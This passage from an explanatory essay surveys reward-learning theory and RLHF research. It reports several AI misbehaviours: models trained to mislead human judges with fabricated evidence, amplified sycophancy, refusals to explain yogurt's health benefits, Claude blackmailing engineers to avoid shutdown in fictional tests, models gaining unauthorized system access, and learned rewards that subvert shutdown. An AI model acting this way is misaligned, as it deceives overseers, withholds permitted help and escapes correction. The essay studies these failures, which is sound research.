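The second commuter's rewards are the first's after potential shaping with a credit of −1,000 at the café. With a discount factor of 0.99, the shaping cancels out and the two commuters behave identically, but with 0.98 it leaves a remainder. A credit of k adds 0.99k to the first leg of the detour and subtracts k from the second, which is discounted to 0.98k. This leaves 0.01k, or −10 when k = −1,000, which outweighs the detour's advantage of 4.8. The derivation in the paper's appendix also gives the remainder as the difference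 between the discount factors times the credit.

Since the commuters behave identically, the learner has to give the same answer for both. But at 0.98, the detour is better for the first commuter and the direct walk is better for the second, so no answer is right for both. With other rewards, two people can behave identically at 0.99 and have exactly opposite rankings at 0.98. Their rewards are then at a distance of 1, and any single answer must be at least 0.5 from one of them.

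Evaluating rewards at the people's own discount factor of 0.99 doesn't solve the problem. The two commuters then want the same thing, but the learner can't tell which of its candidate rewards is right. One candidate gives 0.1 for walking to the café and 10 for going on to the office. Another gives 980.1 and −990. Both make the detour worth 9.9 at the learner's assumed discount factor of 0.98, so both fit the commuters' behavior. At 0.99, the detour is worth 10 under the first candidate and 0 under the second. Whichever discount factor is used for evaluation, the learner's wrong one does damage through ambiguity that would be harmless if it were right.

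An AI that uses the wrong discount factor, 0.98, for both learning and planning can still choose the right route in the old environment. The learned reward has to reproduce how often the commuters take each route, and in the Boltzmann model the most common route is the best one, so the two errors cancel out. This doesn't count as a success under the theorem, which evaluates the true and the learned reward with the same discount factor. The problem appears when developers correct the discount factor after learning, or give the reward to an AI that plans further ahead.

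### Wrong beliefs about the environment

The same result holds if the learner is slightly wrong about how the environment works. Suppose the cyclist from an earlier example arrives wet with probability 0.21, and the learner assumes 0.2. Adding 210 to the reward for arriving dry and subtracting 790 from the reward for arriving wet doesn't change the cyclist's behavior, because 0.79 × 210 = 0.21 × 790. In the learner's calculation, the same change makes cycling worth 10 more.

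When the learner is badly wrong, the damage doesn't require such large numbers. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid where a person who tries to go right is equally likely to move right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. With matching rewards for the other directions, both functions lead to the same behavior on the slippery grid. On a grid that isn't slippery, however, one rewards going right and the other going left.

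### Nearly the same behavior, opposite preferences

Skalse and Abate's third result doesn't depend on any particular parameter. It applies to every *continuous* behavior model, such as the Boltzmann model, in which a small enough change in the reward causes only a small change in behavior. In such a model, some pairs of people behave almost identically but rank all policies in opposite orders. A learner whose model of behavior is slightly wrong can mistake one person for the other, so there is no guaranteed bound below 1 on the STARC distance between the learned and true rewards. Estimating a person's behavior from limited data creates the same risk.

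A person who prefers cake to salad by 0.001 chooses cake 50.025% of the time, and one who prefers salad by 0.001 chooses cake 49.975% of the time. Mistaking one person's reward function for the other's gives a STARC distance of 1 but a regret of only 0.001. Excluding very small reward functions doesn't remove such pairs, because potential shaping can make the rewards arbitrarily large without making the choice between the dishes any more important.

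This makes the result less worrying only if people's choices are fairly consistent. Rewards can be inferred from behavior only relative to the temperature, which is how random the person's choices are. If someone picks a pension plan almost at random because the documents are confusing, the learned difference in reward between the plans will be close to zero, and a tiny error in the model can reverse it, even though a lot of money may be at stake.

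### Why both groups can be right

Skalse thinks these theorems mean that, in practice, small errors in a learner's assumptions can probably lead to large errors in its reward, and "would not currently put much hope on IRL", even with new AI breakthroughs. Hong and colleagues conclude that better models of people lead to better rewards. Both conclusions rest on valid theorems about different questions.

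| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Possible rewards | A known form with some unknown numbers | Any reward function |
| Leftover ambiguity | None, by assumption | As much as the behavior model allows |
| Error in the reward | Squared difference between the unknown numbers | STARC distance |
| Type of guarantee | Average over possible data | Must hold for every true reward |

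In the commuter example, the errors are large only because the learner allows a wide range of rewards, such as −990 and 1,010. Suppose it already knows that the direct walk is worth 5 and that walking to the café is worth 0, so it only has to find the reward for going from the café to the office. If it assumes a discount factor of 0.98 instead of 0.99, it will estimate this reward at 10.10 instead of 10, an error of 1%.

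Even without such exact knowledge, a limit on the size of the rewards would help. In this small environment, the wrong discount factor shifts the value of the detour by 0.01 times the credit at the café. If the learner could rule out credits larger than 100, the shift would be at most 1. Halving the error in the discount factor would halve this maximum shift, so improving the model would again steadily reduce the possible distortion.

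Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but they warn that this isn't straightforward, because the true reward has to be among those that remain. A restriction that excludes it adds another wrong assumption about the person. For example, if the commuter also enjoys the café, a learner that allows no reward for going there will attribute the enjoyment to the office.

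They also criticize Hong and colleagues for assuming that only one reward fits the data best, which is false in most real cases, and for not establishing how often strong log-concavity holds. These criticisms are fair, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They warn that relying on their bound when its conditions fail could lead to catastrophically bad inferences that nobody notices, and suggest that future work study ambiguity and wrong models together.

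Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a guarantee for every possible reward function can fail because of a single bizarre one. The chance of a large error may still be low if both the true reward and the learner's preferred answers are likely to be simple, but nobody has shown how low it is for real people.

### Mistaking means for ends

People value some things for their own sake and others for what they lead to. A learner can easily confuse the two, and this common mistake can do severe damage even when the rewards are ordinary. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes them, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes them and eats them for her health.

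They describe the learned reward as a mixture:

learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value.

The *value* of a state is the future reward a person can expect from it, compared with the long-run average, and β is the share of value in the mixture. Marklund and colleagues use Van Roy's stepping-stone example, in which the agent rarely leaves an ordinary state for the stepping stone (reward −1) and then the goal (reward M). They prove that for any fixed β above zero, the best policy under the learned reward is to stay on the stepping stone forever, if M is large enough and the agent leaves the ordinary state rarely enough.

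Suppose M is 1,000 and the agent leaves the ordinary state once in 1,000 steps on average. The whole cycle earns about 1 per step. The stepping stone's value is 997 higher than the ordinary state's, because the goal is only one step away. If value makes up just 0.3% of the learned reward, the stepping stone appears to earn about 2 per step, so the AI stays there and earns a true reward of −1 per step.

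Marklund and colleagues identify two features of an environment that make this mistake possible: the AI can't return often to the states people want for their own sake, and it can spend as long as it likes in states that are useful only as a means. They prove the result only for their three-state example, and say that real learned rewards are unlikely to be such an exact mixture. But they also prove that standard reward learning can cause the mistake by itself. If people compare single steps and take into account where each step leads, with unlimited data the learner treats the value of each state as its reward. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of value and reward.

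A slightly wrong discount factor can produce a similar mixture. Suppose the commuter can also wait at the café, which has no reward of its own. Waiting one step costs the commuter 0.1, because the reward of 10 for going to the office is then worth only 9.9. A learner that assumes 0.98 expects a cost of 0.2, so it concludes that waiting must be worth 0.1. In the simplest solution, the learned reward for every step is

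true reward + (0.99 − 0.98) × value of the next state,

where value now means the total discounted reward the person can expect from that state. An AI that plans with 0.98 still goes to the office, since waiting forever is worth only 0.1/0.02 = 5 to it. But for an AI that plans further ahead, with a discount factor of 0.995, waiting forever is worth 0.1/0.005 = 20, and it never leaves the café. All the rewards in this example are small and plausible.

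Marklund and colleagues suggest that an AI therapist could fail in this way. Therapists often treat obsessive-compulsive disorder by asking patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for increasingly long periods. Suppose an AI learns from comparisons between transcripts that short periods of resistance are good. It can repeatedly earn reward for these short periods as long as the patient isn't cured, so it may never ask for longer periods.

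### What this means for the choice of research

These results give researchers who model human mistakes a reason to focus on certain parts of the model. A wrong temperature is usually harmless when the data come from one source. An error about how far ahead people look, what they believe about the world, or whether they are judging a means or an end can badly distort the learned reward. Some of these are hard to measure. For example, Skalse and Abate point out that published estimates of people's discount rates vary widely.

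The mathematics of ambiguity matters more than Hong and colleagues' assumption suggests, because it determines whether better models of people lead to better learned rewards. A useful next step would be to find restrictions on rewards that are realistic for people and strong enough to make small model errors harmless.

Richer feedback could settle the question about the two commuters directly. If each rated the walk to the café on its own, one would give it 0 and the other −990. But if they also counted what the walk leads to, both would give it 9.9, and the learner could not tell them apart. Richer feedback therefore helps only if people can judge a step separately from its consequences, or if the learner can work out how much of each rating reflects those consequences.

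Human correction offers some protection against all of these errors, since anyone would notice an AI that never left the café. The therapist's failure would be harder to spot because every session would look like progress. Marklund and colleagues also describe how learned rewards could undermine correction itself. If people want an AI to shut down, they will approve of the steps it takes toward shutting down. An AI that learns to value those steps for their own sake has a reason to keep taking them without ever shutting down.

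## What the training of language models shows

Language models are the largest practical test of reward learning. Developers have trained them on human preferences for years, and researchers have measured some of the results on tasks much closer to real work than grid worlds are.

### Where each problem enters

To make a reward model for RLHF, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single score. If they then train another language model perfectly against these scores, the result is

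new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(score/τ),

where ∝ means "proportional to" and τ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting point. With a small τ, training pushes hard toward the highest scores.

Evaluator error enters with the comparisons. If raters prefer a wrong answer, a reward model that predicts their choices well will give that answer the higher score. Ambiguity enters when developers fit the reward model. Some of it is harmless, such as a constant added to the scores of all answers to one question. But the data are also consistent with many different scores for answers unlike any that raters saw, and this can matter a great deal. *Overoptimization*, which means training against a flawed score until true quality falls, makes both problems worse because it moves the language model toward answers whose scores are too high.

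Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization. Liu and colleagues explain that this method still contains a reward, equal to τ times the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, plus a constant for each question. Evaluator error and reward ambiguity therefore still affect this method.

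### Answers that convince without being correct

Measuring evaluator error requires tasks with known right answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two such tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote programs. People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had produced them. The 35 people who judged the arguments had three minutes for each. The 10 who judged the programs were students with programming experience. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

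Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a general reward model fitted to chatbot users' preferences and the other with a reward model fitted to judgments that people made of similar arguments without a time limit. They had too few human ratings of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward correlated with the judges' ratings (0.59) almost as strongly as those ratings correlated with each other (0.63).

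| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

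Judges approved more of the model's answers after training, but the share that were correct barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, the judges became less accurate than a coin flip. The trained model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. Its programs became harder to read, so judges had to rely on their own tests. In one case, a trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 27% of the full set. The earlier model's program failed the judge's first test but passed 58% of the full set.

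The judges spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes. Optimization alone doesn't explain them either, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more correct and their wrong outputs misled people much less often.

The time limit probably made the problem worse. Nobody can properly read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words) in three minutes, so these judges resemble the partly informed evaluators that Lang and colleagues analyze. But the problem still occurred with a reward model fitted to untimed judgments. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, so the exact numbers may not apply to current systems.

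### Agreement that comes from the raters

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces how preference data can increase it. Suppose a user suggests a wrong answer and the starting model agrees 30% of the time. If every agreeing reply scores 1 point more than every correction, and τ is 1, training raises the rate of agreement to 54%. If corrections score 1 point more, the rate falls to 14%. When agreement scores higher, a model that knows the right answer, and so agrees only 1% of the time at first, would rise to just 2.7%.

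The effect can also depend on how hard developers optimize. Suppose a model agrees with the user 30% of the time, in ten equally likely ways, and otherwise gives a single correction. Raters prefer each of nine agreeing replies to the correction 60% of the time, but they prefer the tenth, which is absurd, only 1% of the time. Each of the nine scores 0.41 higher than the correction and the absurd reply scores 4.6 lower, so agreeing replies score 0.09 lower on average. Very light training therefore makes the model agree slightly less often. But with τ = 1, agreement rises to 37%, because training nearly eliminates the absurd reply and favors the other nine.

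Shapira and colleagues tested how common this is by taking factual questions and adding pressure from the user, such as a tentative wrong answer or "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

They then tested whether this gap predicts behavior, using *best-of-N* selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. Across all prompts, a model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

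This shows that flawed scores can make a model more sycophantic. The evidence that the flaws come from the raters is less direct, because the experiment didn't measure the raters. It rests on the mathematics and on an earlier finding by Sharma and colleagues that people tend to prefer replies that match the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness. The bias is also limited, since the reward models favored the correction on most prompts.

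Collecting more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't remove such a bias, but a model of the mistake could. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting points from replies that agree with false claims. In the first example, a penalty of 1 point would keep agreement at 30%. They haven't tested this, and it requires a program that reliably detects when a reply endorses a false claim. They also suspect the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt rates the replies, because people may favor answers that match their own misconceptions. If so, independent raters would help.

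### When a reward model fits and training still fails

Training on a reward model can go wrong even when the model predicts raters' judgments well. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, one of the papers in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, states in its subtitle that low training error does not guarantee low regret.

For example, suppose a model's ordinary answers are worth 5 and the reward model scores them correctly, but one answer in 10,000 is worth 0 and the reward model gives it 15. The average error is only 0.0015, yet with τ = 1 the trained model gives the worthless answer 69% of the time. Raising τ to 2 reduces this to 1.5%, but the stronger penalty would also hold back real improvements. Best-of-N selection has the same weakness. It picks the worthless answer 0.1% of the time with 10 samples and 63% of the time with 10,000.

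A low average error in the reward model would be reassuring if the data covered every kind of answer well. If each kind made up at least 1% of the data, the largest error could be at most 100 times the average. Nobody can collect data like that for open-ended text, so *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a limit on regret that grows with the reward model's largest error rather than its average error. Training also changes which answers the language model gives, as Liu and colleagues point out, so it may produce many answers that were rare or missing in the raters' comparisons.

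Real reward models do disagree about such answers. For each task and model size, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models that differed only in the random seeds used in training. The models were about equally accurate on new comparisons similar to their training data. On a chatbot task, the largest ones averaged 69.2% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. When a language model was trained to score well on one of the reward models, their rankings of its answers diverged further.

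The disagreements Eisenstein and colleagues found are an example of reward ambiguity in a working system. More varied comparisons could resolve some of them, whereas the ambiguity in Skalse and colleagues' theorems remains even with unlimited data.

Developers can also use the disagreement as a warning. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a cautious score from several reward models:

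cautious score = −τ ln(average of exp(−score/τ)).

Suppose five reward models give the worthless answer a score of 15 and five give it 0. With τ = 1, its cautious score is about 0.7, well below the scores of ordinary answers. If all ten give it 15, its cautious score is also 15, and the method has no effect. Combining reward models can therefore protect against ambiguity but not against a mistake they all learned from the same raters. Eisenstein and colleagues found that groups of reward models reduced overoptimization, but chatbots trained on them still overused formulaic answers because every model in the group scored those answers highly.

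A reward model kept out of training can reveal errors that developers would otherwise miss. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), models trained to be harmless refused to explain the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, but the separate one penalized them.

A reward model's usefulness for training depends on more than its accuracy, even without overoptimization. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a more accurate reward model can improve a language model more slowly than a less accurate one does, if the more accurate one gives nearly the same score to all the answers the language model is likely to produce. Some errors even help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a case where training on the true reward stalls for a long time at a mediocre answer, while training on a reward that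 scores this answer too low leads directly to the best one.

### Rewards that a program can check

For mathematics and programming, developers increasingly avoid learned rewards. In *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*, a program checks whether an answer is correct and scores it, for example as 1 or 0. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 learned partly in this way. Liu and colleagues explain that the main difficulty is then finding correct answers often enough to learn from them, rather than inferring a hidden reward from noisy opinions. A model may fail a hard problem thousands of times before it first succeeds.

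An automatic check can still fail to measure what people want. Wen and colleagues' reward for programs consisted of two simple tests, and it produced misleading programs. When they used the full set of tests instead, averaging 34 per problem, the programs became more correct. *Fidelity Regret* (2026) shows a similar contrast. Language models proposed designs and used an automatic score to improve their next proposals. More optimization raised regret from 0.56 to 0.67 under a standard that the score represented badly. The same kind of search lowered regret from 0.31 to 0.20 under a standard for which the score led to the best design.

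Checkable rewards therefore remove the need for a model of human behavior, but bring back the older problem of writing a good reward function by hand. They also cover only part of what people want from an AI, because no program can fully check whether advice is kind or whether a refusal was reasonable.

### Written statements of intended behavior

Some developers write down how they want the model to behave. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a language model compares answers using a list of principles, and its choices replace those of human raters. This is much cheaper than using human raters, but the AI judge may have its own biases.

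Anthropic has since also trained its model Claude directly on its constitution, a document about how Claude should act and why. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* after finding that earlier models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests.

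| Extra training | Misbehavior in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the AI explaining its values and reasons | 3% |
| A larger set with reasons, about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own, 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice worked as well as the large set with a small fraction of the data, although it looked much less like the tests. Claude produced it by writing replies and then revising them to fit the constitution more closely. Without that revision, the misbehavior rate was 19%. In separate experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

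Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting good examples with the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF. This worked even worse than the first method in the table, apparently because the reward model was poor at recognizing good behavior in such situations. One would expect this from the ambiguity research when a reward model has to judge an unfamiliar setting.

Written documents can also help resolve ambiguity in examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about their intended behavior before giving them examples of it. Two models given identical examples could still adopt different values if the earlier documents differed. The examples fit more than one set of values, just as choosing cake over salad fits both a taste for sugar and a dislike of leaves. The documents helped determine how the model extended the examples to new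 cases. In that sense, they can supply some of the assumptions that, according to Armstrong and Mindermann, behavior alone can't provide.

Lindsey (2026) gives a less hopeful account in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside its models. In this account, alignment training often generalizes poorly, and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

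The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the test results without reducing misbehavior in separate audits. Their better methods also improved the audit results, but the audits were automated and the experiments used models from 2025. The experiments show that some training generalizes much better than other training, but they don't rule out failures in newer models or in real work.

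### Have language models made reward theory outdated?

Skalse reports that people often respond to the theoretical research by asking why they should study reinforcement learning when language models have overtaken it. Language models learn mostly by predicting text, and Skalse accepts that the final training stage, reward optimization, isn't essential, because fine-tuning on good examples, or just a well-written prompt, can give similar results.

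Skalse replies with the earlier argument about chess. Imitation was enough in early 2025 because people used language models mainly to automate things they already knew how to do, but going beyond that would again require reward optimization.

That forecast has held up well. Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards has become an important part of training, and Kutasov and colleagues list reinforcement learning environments as one of three methods for aligning Claude. AI systems have since proved major open results in mathematics, where software can check a proof and supply a reward. The general claim that language models have made rewards irrelevant is therefore wrong.

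But these rewards come mostly from rules and checkers, like a win in chess, and nobody had to infer them from human behavior. Theorems about which rewards fit a person's choices have little bearing on a proof checker. Skalse's wider questions still apply, especially how far a reward can differ from the intended one before optimizing it does harm. The theory of inferring rewards will matter more if developers want AI to surpass people at work that no program can check, such as designing a city. They could also use written principles and AI judges for such work, but would then need to know how far to trust those judges.

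### Failures that neither program addresses

Even a perfect reward function would not solve the problem of inner alignment. For example, the model might learn a habit that earned high rewards in training but causes harm in other situations. Neither mathematical work on reward ambiguity nor models of human error would prevent this.

Kutasov and colleagues attribute the blackmail mainly to gaps in Claude's training. They conclude that Anthropic's own rewards were mostly not the cause, partly because behavior kept improving during reinforcement learning. Nearly all of Claude's safety training at the time consisted of ordinary chats, while the tests had it act on its own with software tools. In this unfamiliar setting, Claude seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. It behaved worse when the AI in the test had a name other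 than Claude, which may mean that its safety training was tied to the character of Claude.

Other failures are harder to classify. In 2026, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests that deliberately ran without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. That willingness could come from rewards that depend only on whether the task gets done, or the models may never have adopted the limits their developers tried to teach.

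One way to find out is to check how the training reward would score the harmful action. If the score is high, developers need a better reward, and if it is low, they need to examine what the model learned. Examining what a model learned may become harder, because Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Tools that read a model's internal activity might help, but they need testing on failures that arise naturally. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that was almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to produce them, but it did little better than chance on the misleading programs that emerged from ordinary RLHF.
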